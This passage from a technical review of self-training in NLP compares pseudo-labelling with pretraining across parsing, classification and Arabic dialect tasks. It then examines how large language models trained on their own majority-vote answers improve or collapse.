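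Du and colleagues (2021) got a different result from a similar combination. They had no ready-made pool of unlabelled text, so they searched a large bank of web sentences for ones that resembled the task's text. Li and colleagues report that Du's team tried both further pretraining and self-training on the retrieved sentences, and that only self-training helped. This may be because general web text adds little to the data from the network's first pretraining, whereas the text of a particular task has its own vocabulary and style.

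### Parsing with better and better pretraining

If pretraining and self-training teach a network some of the same things, self-training should add less as pretraining gets stronger. *Revisiting Tri-training of Dependency Parsers* (Wagner and Foster, 2021) provides the clearest test. It applied tri-training to four languages with about 20,000 labelled words each (roughly 900 to 1,700 sentences). It compared the same parser with no pretrained features, with FastText word vectors, and with those vectors plus features from either ELMo or multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on about a hundred languages.

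The table gives the percentage of words that the parser attached to the right word with the right grammatical relation, before and after tri-training.

| Pretrained features | English | Hungarian | Uyghur | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 → 79.3 | 77.6 → 79.2 | 66.0 → 67.7 | 61.3 → 62.6 |
| FastText | 78.9 → 80.8 | 79.8 → 81.2 | 66.8 → 68.2 | 62.5 → 63.1 |
| ELMo | 84.0 → 84.9 | 84.3 → 84.9 | 69.8 → 70.6 | 65.6 → 66.8 |
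| Multilingual BERT | 85.7 → 86.0 | 85.5 → 86.3 | 67.4 → 67.5 | 69.3 → 69.9 |

The average gain from tri-training fell from 1.8 points without pretraining to 1.3 with FastText, 0.9 with ELMo and 0.5 with multilingual BERT. Having fewer errors left to remove can explain only part of this drop, because in English tri-training removed 12% of the errors without pretraining but only 2% with multilingual BERT. Pretraining gave much larger gains than tri-training, up to 9 points in English.

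Uyghur fits the pattern less well. Tri-training added only 0.1 points, the one gain in the table that was not statistically significant, even though multilingual BERT was not pretrained on Uyghur and so should have had plenty of room to improve.

In Ruder and Plank's earlier tri-training experiments, some of the benefit may have come from letting three models vote. Voting cannot explain Wagner and Foster's gains, because they compared each tri-trained trio with trios of parsers trained only on the labelled data, selecting from the same number of trios in each case. Tri-training and pretraining both helped more on words missing from the labelled data, which suggests that their benefits partly overlap. It is unclear whether a gain of half a point justifies the computing time. A single run with multilingual BERT typically took three days on one graphics processor, and the whole study used about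 2,500 processor-days.

### Pseudo-labels first, true labels last

Self-training a pretrained classifier still requires choosing which pseudo-labels to trust. Mukherjee and Awadallah (2020) discarded uncertain predictions before selecting examples for a text classifier. Confidence is how strongly a model favours one class over the others, while uncertainty concerns how far the whole prediction can be trusted. One way to estimate uncertainty is to measure how much the prediction changes when the training data change. For example, a network may give a review a 0.99 probability of being positive after one training run and 0.80 after another.

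Karisani built this idea into a single score. In each round, two BERT classifiers train on different random samples, each containing 70% of the labels. An unlabelled document d then gets the score

Score(d) = (Π(1 − Hᵢ) + α) / (J + α)

Here Hᵢ is the entropy of classifier i's prediction, scaled from 0 to 1, and J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two predictions differ. The constant α = 0.0001 prevents division by zero. If both classifiers give a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, J is zero and the score is about 2,800. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.80, the average confidence is nearly the same but the score is below 5. The score therefore depends much more on agreement than on confidence. As in tri-training, this method cannot detect an error that both classifiers make. Two 70% samples of the same labels have about half of those labels in common,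 so if "not bad" is rare in the labelled data, both classifiers may misclassify reviews that contain it.

The other change concerns the order of training. The student learns from the newest pseudo-labels first, then from older ones, which are probably cleaner, and from the true labels last. Networks tend to overwrite what they learned earlier, so the true labels can correct what the pseudo-labels taught. To stop the network from forgetting the pseudo-labels altogether, the loss in the final stage has two parts:

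L = (1 − λ) · (loss on the true labels) + λ · (loss for departing from the network's earlier outputs)

The earlier outputs are the network's predictions for the labelled documents just before this stage, and λ is 0.3.

Karisani tested this on five datasets with 300 and 500 labels, averaging three runs without reporting their spread. With 300 labels, BERT alone classified 81.5% of Amazon reviews correctly, plain self-training 83.3% and the new method 88.1%. On Yelp reviews, plain self-training lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 88.3%, while the new method raised it to 92.6%. With 500 labels, plain self-training made almost no difference on four of the five datasets. It would probably have done worse if Karisani had not used a fifth of the training set to choose how many pseudo-labels to add. The new method used the whole unlabelled set.

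Selection by uncertainty seems to be useful in itself. With 300 labels, a 2021 method that filters by both confidence and uncertainty beat plain self-training on all five datasets, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. With 500 labels, it was 0.2 to 3.0 points ahead on four datasets and 0.1 points behind on the fifth.

The order of training mattered more than the score, at least on the hardest dataset, tweets that may report a drug's side effects. With 500 labels, the full method had an F-score of 42.1 on the rare positive class. Replacing the special score with ordinary confidence lowered this to 39.4, and training on true and pseudo-labels together lowered it to 35.7. Counting each pseudo-label as half a true label raised the latter result only to 36.5, and other weights did no better. He and colleagues had found something similar in translation, where training on human translations last removed most of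 the need to select pseudo-labels.

### Learning features from a parser's trees

Rotman and Reichart went further and never trained the final parser to reproduce its own trees. Their method uses the trees only to learn features:

1. Train a parser on the labelled sentences and run it on the unlabelled ones.
2. Turn each tree into simple tags for its words.
3. Train separate recurrent networks to predict these tags from the sentence.
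4. Join those networks to a fresh parser, and train the result on the labelled sentences alone.

In "The dog chased a cat", for example, the verb "chased" is at the top of the tree. One set of tags records how many words depend directly on each word, which is two for "chased" and one for "dog". Another records each word's distance from the root, which is one step for "chased" and two for "dog". A third records where to find the word that each word depends on, which for "dog" is the first verb to its right. If the first parser gets a tree wrong, the new parser gets a somewhat misleading feature, but it can learn to give that feature less weight by training on the hand-labelled sentences.

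They trained the first English parser on a full set of 34,967 labelled news sentences and tested the method on six other kinds of text, such as telephone conversations and web pages. The first parser attached and labelled an average of 83.2% of words correctly. Ordinary self-training lowered this average to 82.4%, with a loss in all six domains, while the feature method raised it to 86.9%. In four domains, the feature method beat parsers trained on the domain's own labels, although those parsers had far fewer labelled sentences than the news parser.

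Rotman and Reichart conclude that traditional self-training has limited power, but their results for it are better when the domain stays the same. With 500 labelled sentences, plain self-training improved the neural parser in six of seven English domains and in all ten other languages they tried. The average gains were 1.2 points for the English domains and 1.6 points for the other languages. They also note that older dependency parsers without neural networks had often failed to benefit from self-training. Linear models therefore had no clear advantage in parsing.

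A control experiment makes these gains harder to interpret. It added a randomly initialised network to the parser and trained both on the 500 labels, without any unlabelled text. This gained 1.9 points in English and 1.6 in the other languages, as much as self-training did. The feature method gained 3.6 points in English, so about half of that gain came from the extra network. Under domain shift the control gained only 0.5 points, so most of the benefit there came from the trees.

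Their main experiments used fixed word vectors. When they added ELMo's features to both parsers, the feature method's average gain in English fell from 3.6 points to 1.9, which also suggests that pretraining provides some of the same benefit. They reported significance tests but not how much the scores varied between runs.

### From standard Arabic to dialects

Most labelled Arabic text is in the standard written language, while most people speak and often write in dialects. Khalifa, Abdul-Mageed and Shaalan (2021), in *Self-Training Pre-Trained Language Models…*, used self-training to adapt a model to dialects. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual network, to find names, using about 150,000 labelled words of standard Arabic. The network then labelled 27,000 online comments in Egyptian, Gulf and Levantine Arabic. They added a comment to the training set only if the network's confidence in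 the label of every word passed a threshold.

Self-training raised the F-score on dialect tweets from 40.1 to 50.1. This was the best of six settings, though separate development data also favoured the threshold it used, 0.90. The other five settings gained between 1.9 and 7.8 points. With the larger version of XLM-R, the F-score rose from 47.4 to 55.4. In part-of-speech tagging, with 350 labelled tweets in standard Arabic, self-training raised accuracy by 2.4 points in Egyptian, 1.4 in Gulf and 1.7 in Levantine. It still helped when the researchers added labelled dialect tweets to the training data, and helped most when they added only a fifth of those available. They do not report how much the results varied between runs.

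Nearly all of the improvement on names came from fewer false positives. On the development tweets, words wrongly marked as names fell from 159 to 64, while correctly marked ones rose only from 155 to 165. One of the corrected errors involves a dialect word for "we want" that looks like the standard word for "prophet". A person's name often follows "prophet" in standard text, so the first model marked names where there were none. This is a coherent error in the sense used throughout this report, and self-training removed it.

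The selection rule may explain how. A comment would usually fail the threshold if the model was unsure whether a word in it was a name, so the accepted comments probably contained many dialect words that the model had confidently labelled as non-names. Training on them would make the model less likely to label words as names. The drawback is that the self-trained model missed some unusual names. It recognised the surname of the Egyptian politician Kamal el-Ganzouri when his first name came before it, but not in another comment where the surname stood alone.

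The dialect text itself also helped. When Khalifa and colleagues replaced the dialect comments with the same amount of standard Arabic, the average F-score on development data fell from 46.3 to 43.7.

### Confidence after a change of domain

The Arabic result depends on confidence still helping to separate correct predictions from wrong ones when the text changes. Liu, Wang and Long (2021), in *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation*, measured how much less reliable confidence becomes after a change of domain, using images of objects instead of text. They computed the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The figure was 0.89 when the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same source and 0.78 when they came from different sources.

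The pseudo-labels were also badly distributed over the classes. If more examples are labelled as cars than there are cars, the surplus labels must be wrong. The total surplus is half the sum of the absolute differences between each class's true share and its share of the pseudo-labels. It stayed at about 26% throughout training, even as the error rate fell, so the accuracy of the pseudo-labels could not exceed about 74%.

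Their remedy checks the pseudo-labels against data with known answers. A second output layer trains only on pseudo-labels from the new domain, and the method then adjusts the shared lower layers so that this layer also does well on the original labelled data. This check would detect labels that are mostly nonsense, but it might miss an error carried over from the original domain. If "quiet" is a criticism in book reviews and the teacher treats it as one in blender reviews too, the second layer will learn that "quiet" is negative and still do well on books.

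They also replaced the usual penalty on entropy with a family of gentler ones. One is 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each class. For two classes, it pushes a prediction of 0.60 towards certainty about as hard as the usual penalty does, but it pushes a prediction of 0.99 less than half as hard, so a wrong label is easier to reverse. The complete method beat earlier ones on 21 of 25 tasks in object recognition and sentiment classification.

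### A direct contest

Shi, Tonolini and colleagues (2023) made the fullest comparison between self-training and task-adaptive pretraining in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models*. They varied the number of labels, the amount of unlabelled text and how closely that text matched the labelled data. All methods used RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, and the same five random samples of labels.

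They tested five methods that they called self-training. Four were FixMatch and its variants Dash, FlexMatch and AdaMatch, all of which used back-translation to alter the text. The variants differ from FixMatch mainly in how they set the threshold for selecting pseudo-labels, and AdaMatch also corrects the balance of classes in the pseudo-labels. The fifth, VAT, uses only consistency regularisation and does not select pseudo-labels.

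The table gives F-scores averaged over the classes, with the standard deviation over five runs. The unlabelled pools ranged from 23,000 film reviews to 500,000 questions from Yahoo.

| Data | Labels | Labels only | Task-adaptive pretraining | FixMatch | AdaMatch | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 83.3 ± 7.4 | 86.9 ± 2.8 | 93.4 ± 0.1 | 94.4 ± 0.4 | 90.2 ± 0.9 |
| Film reviews | 100 | 88.7 ± 0.2 | 90.9 ± 0.6 | 93.4 ± 0.1 | 94.7 ± 0.2 | 92.0 ± 0.4 |
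| Film-review sentences | 40 | 74.7 ± 6.1 | 82.6 ± 4.0 | 37.3 ± 8.5 | 42.6 ± 13.3 | 75.0 ± 12.0 |
| Film-review sentences | 100 | 84.0 ± 2.7 | 85.4 ± 2.4 | 66.4 ± 21.3 | 83.1 ± 4.4 | 86.2 ± 3.4 |
| News topics | 40 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | 84.0 ± 1.3 | 75.6 ± 8.7 | 82.7 ± 5.9 | 87.5 ± 1.0 |
| News topics | 200 | 88.0 ± 0.8 | 88.7 ± 0.7 | 88.8 ± 0.6 | 88.6 ± 0.4 | 89.5 ± 0.7 |
| Amazon reviews, 5 classes | 250 | 53.1 ± 0.7 | 58.4 ± 0.7 | 55.9 ± 1.1 | 55.5 ± 2.8 | 52.2 ± 1.3 |
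| Amazon reviews, 5 classes | 1,000 | 57.2 ± 0.1 | 60.6 ± 0.1 | 59.0 ± 0.5 | 59.0 ± 0.7 | 57.5 ± 0.2 |
| Yahoo questions, 10 topics | 500 | 65.4 ± 0.3 | 68.8 ± 0.7 | 67.5 ± 1.0 | 68.0 ± 0.7 | 66.9 ± 0.5 |
| Yahoo questions, 10 topics | 2,000 | 68.5 ± 0.3 | 71.5 ± 0.3 | 69.6 ± 0.4 | 69.5 ± 0.3 | 68.6 ± 0.2 |

Task-adaptive pretraining beat all five methods in half of the ten settings, and VAT won in three of the others. The methods that select pseudo-labels clearly won only on whole film reviews. There, with just 20 labels, AdaMatch scored 94.4, slightly more than the same network trained on all 23,000 true labels (93.9).

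The length of the film reviews may explain their results. A whole review averages about 150 words and usually contains several signs of the writer's opinion. If a paraphrase loses one, others remain, and the network can learn each sign from the rest. A single sentence may contain only one sign. Shi and colleagues also suspected that the short, vague sentences were part of the problem, though they did not test length separately.

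#### Too few labels

With two labelled reviews per class, all five methods usually scored about 33 on film reviews, while training on the labels alone scored around 60. A model scores 33 when it puts every review in the same class, because its F-scores of 67 for that class and zero for the other average to 33. Shi and colleagues call 33 the level of random guessing, but guessing at random between two equally common classes would score about 50. On Yahoo questions with one label per topic, several methods scored about 1.8, which is the score for choosing the same one of ten topics every time. The networks had therefore come to favour one class until it replaced the others in their predictions.

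More unlabelled text made this worse. With four labelled reviews, FlexMatch scored 57.3 when it had ten unlabelled reviews and 33.4 when it had 500. Task-adaptive pretraining did not collapse, but it did not always help. On Amazon reviews with 20 labels, it at best matched training on the labels alone, and with the full 250,000 unlabelled reviews it scored 1.9 points lower.

The collapse seems to depend on the kind of pseudo-label. Li and colleagues self-trained BERT on the same film-review sentences with 67 labels and gained 2 points, while FixMatch and AdaMatch lost more than 30 points with 40 labels. Li and colleagues used soft labels and few rounds, so nothing turned the teacher's uncertain predictions into confident ones. But the networks and label counts differ, and VAT, which makes no hard labels, also collapsed with only four labelled reviews.

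#### Too little unlabelled text

Self-training also needs a large pool of unlabeled text. Shi and colleagues looked at the smallest pools, of 100 to 20,000 texts, leaving out the lowest label counts. FlexMatch or AdaMatch scored below training on the labeled texts alone in 33 of 66 comparisons. Task-adaptive pretraining did not score below that baseline in any of its 33 comparisons, and it gained about 5% with a pool of 1,000 Yahoo questions.

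Self-training needs a larger pool of unlabelled text when there are more labels, because more labels make the baseline harder to beat. On Amazon reviews, it needed about 5,000 unlabelled reviews to outperform a baseline with 100 labels, and about 100,000 to outperform one with 10,000.

#### Text from another domain

In one test, networks trained on labelled whole film reviews and unlabelled sentences from film reviews, or the reverse, then classified the kind of text that had no labels. FlexMatch and AdaMatch both fell to 33, the score for assigning every text to the same class. Task-adaptive pretraining performed well, scoring 89.7 on the sentences with 200 labelled whole reviews, compared with 88.6 with 200 labelled sentences.

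Another test paired labelled examples from the task with unlabelled text from a different source. With 100 labelled sentences, AdaMatch fell from 83.1 to 49.2 when the unlabelled text consisted of whole reviews, whereas task-adaptive pretraining rose from 85.4 to 88.5. The mismatch did less damage when the two kinds of text were similar. With 100 labelled film reviews and unlabelled Amazon reviews, AdaMatch scored 92.4 and task-adaptive pretraining scored 91.4.

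Self-training can cross domains, as the gains in Arabic show. There the first teacher learned to recognise names from 150,000 labelled words rather than 100 or 200 reviews, and its pseudo-labels were added to the training data gradually. The theory of gradual shift also requires a teacher that starts out reasonably accurate. The failures that Shi and colleagues report combine a weak teacher with a change of domain, and both test directions use the same pair of datasets.

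### What self-training adds to pretraining

The table summarizes the main comparisons. "Pretraining" means extra features or further training from raw text, and "both" means pretraining plus self-training. The scores use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row. The table includes deviations where the researchers reported them.

| Study | Task | Labels | Labels only | Self-training | Pretraining | Both |
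|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Film-review sentences | 67 | 72.0 | 74.1 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Matching questions to answers | 1,047 | 79.1 ± 0.8 | 80.2 ± 0.7 | 82.0 ± 0.5 | 83.1 ± 0.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Names in news | 140 sentences | 78.8 ± 1.1 | 81.6 ± 1.1 | 79.3 ± 1.6 | 82.2 ± 1.3 |
| Karisani | Drug side effects | 500 | 31.2 | 42.1 | 35.2 | 44.3 |
| Wagner and Foster | English parsing (tri-training) | 1,226 sentences | 76.6 | 79.3 | 85.7 | 86.0 |
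| Rotman and Reichart | Parsing, news to six domains | 34,967 sentences | 83.2 | 82.4 | 84.0 | not tested |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Names, standard Arabic to dialect | 150,000 words | 40.1 | 50.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Shi and colleagues | Film reviews (AdaMatch) | 20 | 83.3 ± 7.4 | 94.4 ± 0.4 | 86.9 ± 2.8 | not tested |
| Shi and colleagues | Film-review sentences (AdaMatch) | 40 | 74.7 ± 6.1 | 42.6 ± 13.3 | 82.6 ± 4.0 | not tested |
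| Shi and colleagues | Yahoo questions (AdaMatch) | 2,000 | 68.5 ± 0.3 | 69.5 ± 0.3 | 71.5 ± 0.3 | 69.8 ± 0.3 |

Six rows have all four scores. In four of them, self-training added less with pretraining than without it, and in the other two it added about the same either way. Pretraining therefore provides some of what self-training would add, but far from all of it. Recognising names seems to gain more from pseudo-labels than other tasks do, perhaps because a network can learn from raw text that a word behaves like a name, but not which category the annotators would choose.

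The Yahoo row is the exception, because self-training made a further-pretrained network 1.7 points worse there. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence against relying on pseudo-labels. It is at least evidence against one training procedure, whose hard labels and tens of thousands of updates may have overwritten what the network learned from the extra pretraining. Li and colleagues' gentler procedure preserved that learning on six other tasks, but none of these studies ran both procedures on the same data.

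### Linear and other learners under one procedure

All these networks are deep, so the comparisons provide little evidence about whether a linear model would have gained more. Wagner and Foster describe a more relevant study, in which Fazakis and colleagues (2016) combined self-training, co-training and tri-training with a range of learning algorithms on 52 datasets. Self-training with logistic model trees ranked first. A logistic model tree sorts examples into groups by a series of simple tests, then applies a separate logistic regression to each group, so it is linear within each group but not overall.

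That result is compatible with the common view, since a mostly linear learner did best with plain self-training. But the ranking is by final performance, which depends partly on how good each algorithm was to begin with, so it doesn't measure how much self-training improved each one. Fazakis and colleagues also did not try logistic model trees with co-training or tri-training, so the ranking can't show how much of the result came from the learner and how much from the method.

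### Labels from a separate large model

By 2025, someone with few labels could also use a large language model to label text, then train a small classifier on those labels. The small classifier costs less to run on millions of documents than the large model. Researchers have also used large models within older methods, as in *ReHear* and the sentiment classifier of Li, Liu and Chen.

Training on another model's labels is not self-training, and it affects the classifier's errors differently. If the small classifier mistakes a "not bad" review for a negative one, training on its own pseudo-label strengthens the mistake, whereas training on a correct label from the large model counteracts it, just as a correct human label would.

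The large model also does not learn from the student, so labelling the reviews again will mostly produce the same labels, and there is no reason to expect its error rate to rise from round to round. Earlier results support using an outside labeller, since the part-of-speech taggers of 2003 gained far more from each other's labels than from their own.

But a large model used as a separate labeller can still make systematic errors. It may interpret "not bad" correctly but apply the wrong definition of the task. If the dataset counts lukewarm reviews as negative and the large model labels them all positive, the student will learn the large model's definition, and labelling another million reviews will reinforce it. Revising the large model's instructions could fix all these labels at once, if someone notices the problem in a hand-labelled sample.

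Another check is to keep only the labels on which the large model agrees with a small classifier trained on human labels. The two may make some of the same mistakes, such as mislabeling sarcasm, but they are less likely to do so than a student and an earlier copy of itself.

People still have to label the test set, because testing on the large model's labels would overstate the student's performance. The feedback returns if the student later takes over the labelling or the large model starts to train on its own answers.

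## 2022 to 2026: language models trained on their own answers

Since 2022, researchers have improved large language models by training them on their own answers. This brings back the feedback loop that a separate labeller avoids. Most of this work is on mathematics, where a program can compare solutions by their final answers alone. Some models more than doubled their accuracy, but others learned to give the same answer to nearly every question.

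### From majority votes to rewards

A language model chooses each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so it can write many different solutions to one question. The most frequent final answer is usually more reliable than the answer from a single attempt. A majority-vote label is this most frequent answer, used as if it were correct, even if fewer than half of the solutions reach it. If 25 of 64 solutions end in 12, 10 end in 15 and the rest are scattered among other answers, the label is 12.

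In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used such votes to train a model with 540 billion weights. The model wrote step-by-step solutions to unlabelled questions, and they fine-tuned it on the solutions whose answers it reached most consistently. Apart from the vote, this is ordinary self-training with hard pseudo-labels. Accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1% on school mathematics problems and by 4.4 to 4.8 points on three other tests.

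Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries various answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. They called the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the true answers:

1. Sample 64 solutions to a question.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the label.
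3. Give each solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Make solutions with above-average rewards for that question more probable, and the others less probable.
5. Repeat with the updated model, whose votes supply new labels.

The table shows how often (in per cent) a single answer was correct before and after training. AIME and AMC are American school competitions, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

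| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |

Wilson, Huang and Huang point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer over 64 samples on MATH-500 also rose, from 66.4% to 85.2%. If the model had learned only its own majority answer to each question, this accuracy could not have risen above 66.4%, so training on some questions must have improved its answers to others.

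Some of the early gains may have little to do with mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average length of a smaller Qwen model's solutions fell from 2,339 tokens (words or parts of words) to 624, under a limit of 3,072. When Wilson and colleagues trained a model on true answers, the share of its solutions in which a program could find a final answer rose from 67% to 84% after eight steps. A model can learn to finish its solutions even from wrong labels, because an unfinished solution gets no reward whichever answer wins the vote.

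### Correct rewards from wrong labels

Zuo and colleagues found that only 37% of the initial labels for AIME 2024 were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. They call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the true answer is 12, and three of 20 solutions give 15, two give 12 and the other fifteen each give a different wrong answer. The label is the most common answer, 15, so the model gets the wrong reward for five solutions. The other fifteen get no reward, as they would if the label were 12, so 75% of the rewards are correct.

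The 92% is only about five points higher than the score of a rule that never rewards any answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with 13% of its AIME answers correct, so that rule would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. In the example, the update still makes 15 more probable and 12 less probable. Lucky hits limit the number of wrong rewards, but they don't explain how a model learns to solve a question when its vote was wrong.

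### Improvement followed by collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) independently developed much the same method and trained for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 competition problems and tested it on others. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did when the model was trained on true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at roughly double its starting level, and then fell sharply.

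As accuracy fell, the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. A model that always gives the same answer always agrees with its own majority answer, so it gets the highest possible reward. The objective rewards a wrong answer as much as a correct one if the model repeats both equally often.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues reported in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026) that prolonged training with majority votes helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics. It improved at both mathematics and science, while the other models failed. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, improved at science for a while but collapsed after 500 updates, as its answers converged on a single output.

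These results are less favourable than those of Zuo and colleagues, who also reported gains for Llama models. One likely reason is that Zuo and colleagues tested each model on the questions it had trained on, whereas Rahman and colleagues trained on 1,024 questions and tested on others. Preparation also mattered, since a Llama model with 3 billion weights did learn from majority votes after further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuning on worked solutions. The model's architecture was unchanged, so it had not made the earlier failure unavoidable.

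In November 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues published the clearest example of confirmation bias, in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 240 passes through the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Nearly all its labels were wrong from the start. The share of solutions that agreed with the majority approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero, though accuracy had started at only 0.8%.

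Test-time reinforcement learning caused a larger loss on 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions, lowering the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%. The questions have up to ten options, so choosing the same letter every time would score about 10%. Across five models and six tests, the method raised final accuracy in 23 of 30 cases, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on all six tests, so these failures were concentrated in the weaker models.

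### More votes can't correct a wrong majority

Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a vote can be wrong. The model may favour a wrong answer, or it may favour the right one but happen to produce a wrong majority in that sample. Only the second problem shrinks with more samples. For a question with two possible answers, if the model is right with probability q, the chance that m samples produce a different majority from the model's true preference is at most

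exp(−2m(q − ½)²)

If q is 0.6, a vote of 33 samples is wrong about 12% of the time, and a vote of 101 samples about 2%. If q is 0.4, the same votes are wrong about 88% and 98% of the time, because the wrong label is more likely to win as samples are added. Without the true answer, the two cases can look identical, since the majority label gets about 60% of the votes in both.

Wang and colleagues analyze the labels separately from the effect those labels have on the rest of the model. A month earlier, Wilson and colleagues had argued that this effect determines whether wrong labels do harm.

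### How errors cancel over a batch

A model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one question changes its answers to others. Wilson and colleagues estimate that, at batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that question, and the other questions in the batch caused the rest. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's answer to its own question. The effect of wrong labels depends on whether those in a batch push the weights in the same direction.

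Let G be the update that a batch would produce with true answers, and G′ the update that it produces with majority votes. The two differ only because of questions on which the vote is wrong. Wilson and colleagues split the difference into two parts:

G′ = (1 − β)G + E

The first part is shrinkage, β, which makes the step in the right direction shorter. The second is misdirection, E, which is at right angles to G and so changes the direction of the update. If R is the length of E divided by the length of G, then

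R² = ε · (sₑ²/s²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong majority vote. For a single question, s is the typical length of the true gradient, and sₑ is the typical length of the sideways error. The alignment ρ is the average similarity in direction between the true gradients of two questions, and ρₑ is the same measure for the errors. Both measures are 0 if the directions are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

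The formula follows from how arrows add up. If 100 arrows of length 1 point the same way, their sum has length 100. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the sum has a length of about 10. The true gradients share a direction, so in a large batch their sum grows almost in proportion to B. The sum of unrelated errors grows only with the square root of B, so R shrinks towards zero, however many votes are wrong. But if the errors share a direction, R approaches ε(sₑ/s)√(ρₑ/ρ), and a larger batch cannot reduce it further.

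The table shows how far misdirection would turn the update, assuming no shrinkage, 40% wrong votes, ρ = 0.02, and sₑ = s.

| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0) | As aligned as the true gradients (ρₑ = 0.02) | Five times as aligned (ρₑ = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29° | 30° | 35° |
| 256 | 14° | 24° | 41° |
| 2,048 | 6° | 22° | 42° |

The same arithmetic applies to linear models. In logistic regression, wrong labels on two reviews that share no words change different weights, while wrong labels on many reviews containing "not bad" all change the same weight.

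Wilson and colleagues measured the alignment in Qwen3-4B-Base. For questions where the vote was right, the true gradients had an average alignment of 0.022. The errors had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as with random rewards. They estimate that the shared signal overtakes the part specific to each question at about 37 questions per batch, and their batches contained 256.

They also compared the directions of whole updates in five models from the Qwen and Llama families. Because of sampling noise, two updates computed from true answers to different questions had cosines between 0.37 and 0.84. Once they corrected for this noise, the cosine between the vote-based update and the true-answer update was 1 within the margin of error for all five models.

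### Random flips and flips by rule

Wilson and colleagues corrupted the true rewards of Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways to separate the effects of the number of errors and their coherence. One method flipped rewards at random. The other flipped about the same share by marking the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives the corrected cosine between each resulting update and the true update, where 1 means the same direction and a negative value means that the resulting update points away from the true one.

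| Rewards flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 are due to sampling error, and the random result at 30% was too noisy for a reliable margin of error, but the contrast is still large. Flipping rewards at random with probability ε leaves an average update of (1 − 2ε)G. Flipping 30% of them therefore shortens the average update to 40% of its original length without changing its direction, much as scattered errors only weakened the signal from the "gripping" reviews.

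The shared rule's errors were about five times as aligned as the true gradients. In the formula, misdirection depends on the size of the errors as well as their alignment. The errors of a separate reward model, trained to judge solutions, were even more aligned, yet its corrected cosine was 0.98.

Cancellation also helps explain how training on majority votes can correct wrong majorities. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the vote-based update would still make correct answers more probable on 82% of them, because the effect of the other questions in the batch outweighed that of each wrong label. They also tested the model on 134 difficult problems outside the training set, 66 of which started with a wrong majority. After 20 steps, 13 of those 66 had a correct majority, while only three of the other 68 had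 gone from right to wrong.

### Training on true answers still ends ahead

Although the updates were similar, training on true answers produced a better model than training on majority votes. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with true answers. The difference was much smaller for single answers, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 points with true answers. Majority-vote training therefore mostly taught the model to give its most common answer on the first attempt, and made that answer only slightly more accurate.

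Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, so Wilson and colleagues conclude that something other than misdirection within each step must cause it. The cause may be that errors build up over time. Across nine successive steps, the errors of different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true updates and 0.001 for random rewards. The total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the steps had been unrelated.

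Their training runs also stopped early, after 26 steps, and used only one model. The randomness of the vote-trained model's output had begun to rise sharply after step 15. Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak only after hundreds of updates. The evidence that errors cancel therefore comes from early in training, when majority votes had worked in the other experiments too.

### When errors become coherent

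The successes and the collapses are compatible if errors are mostly unrelated at first and become coherent later, or if they are coherent from the start on some tasks. Wilson and colleagues expect coherent errors where misconceptions are common, and where a model revisits the same questions until its errors accumulate.

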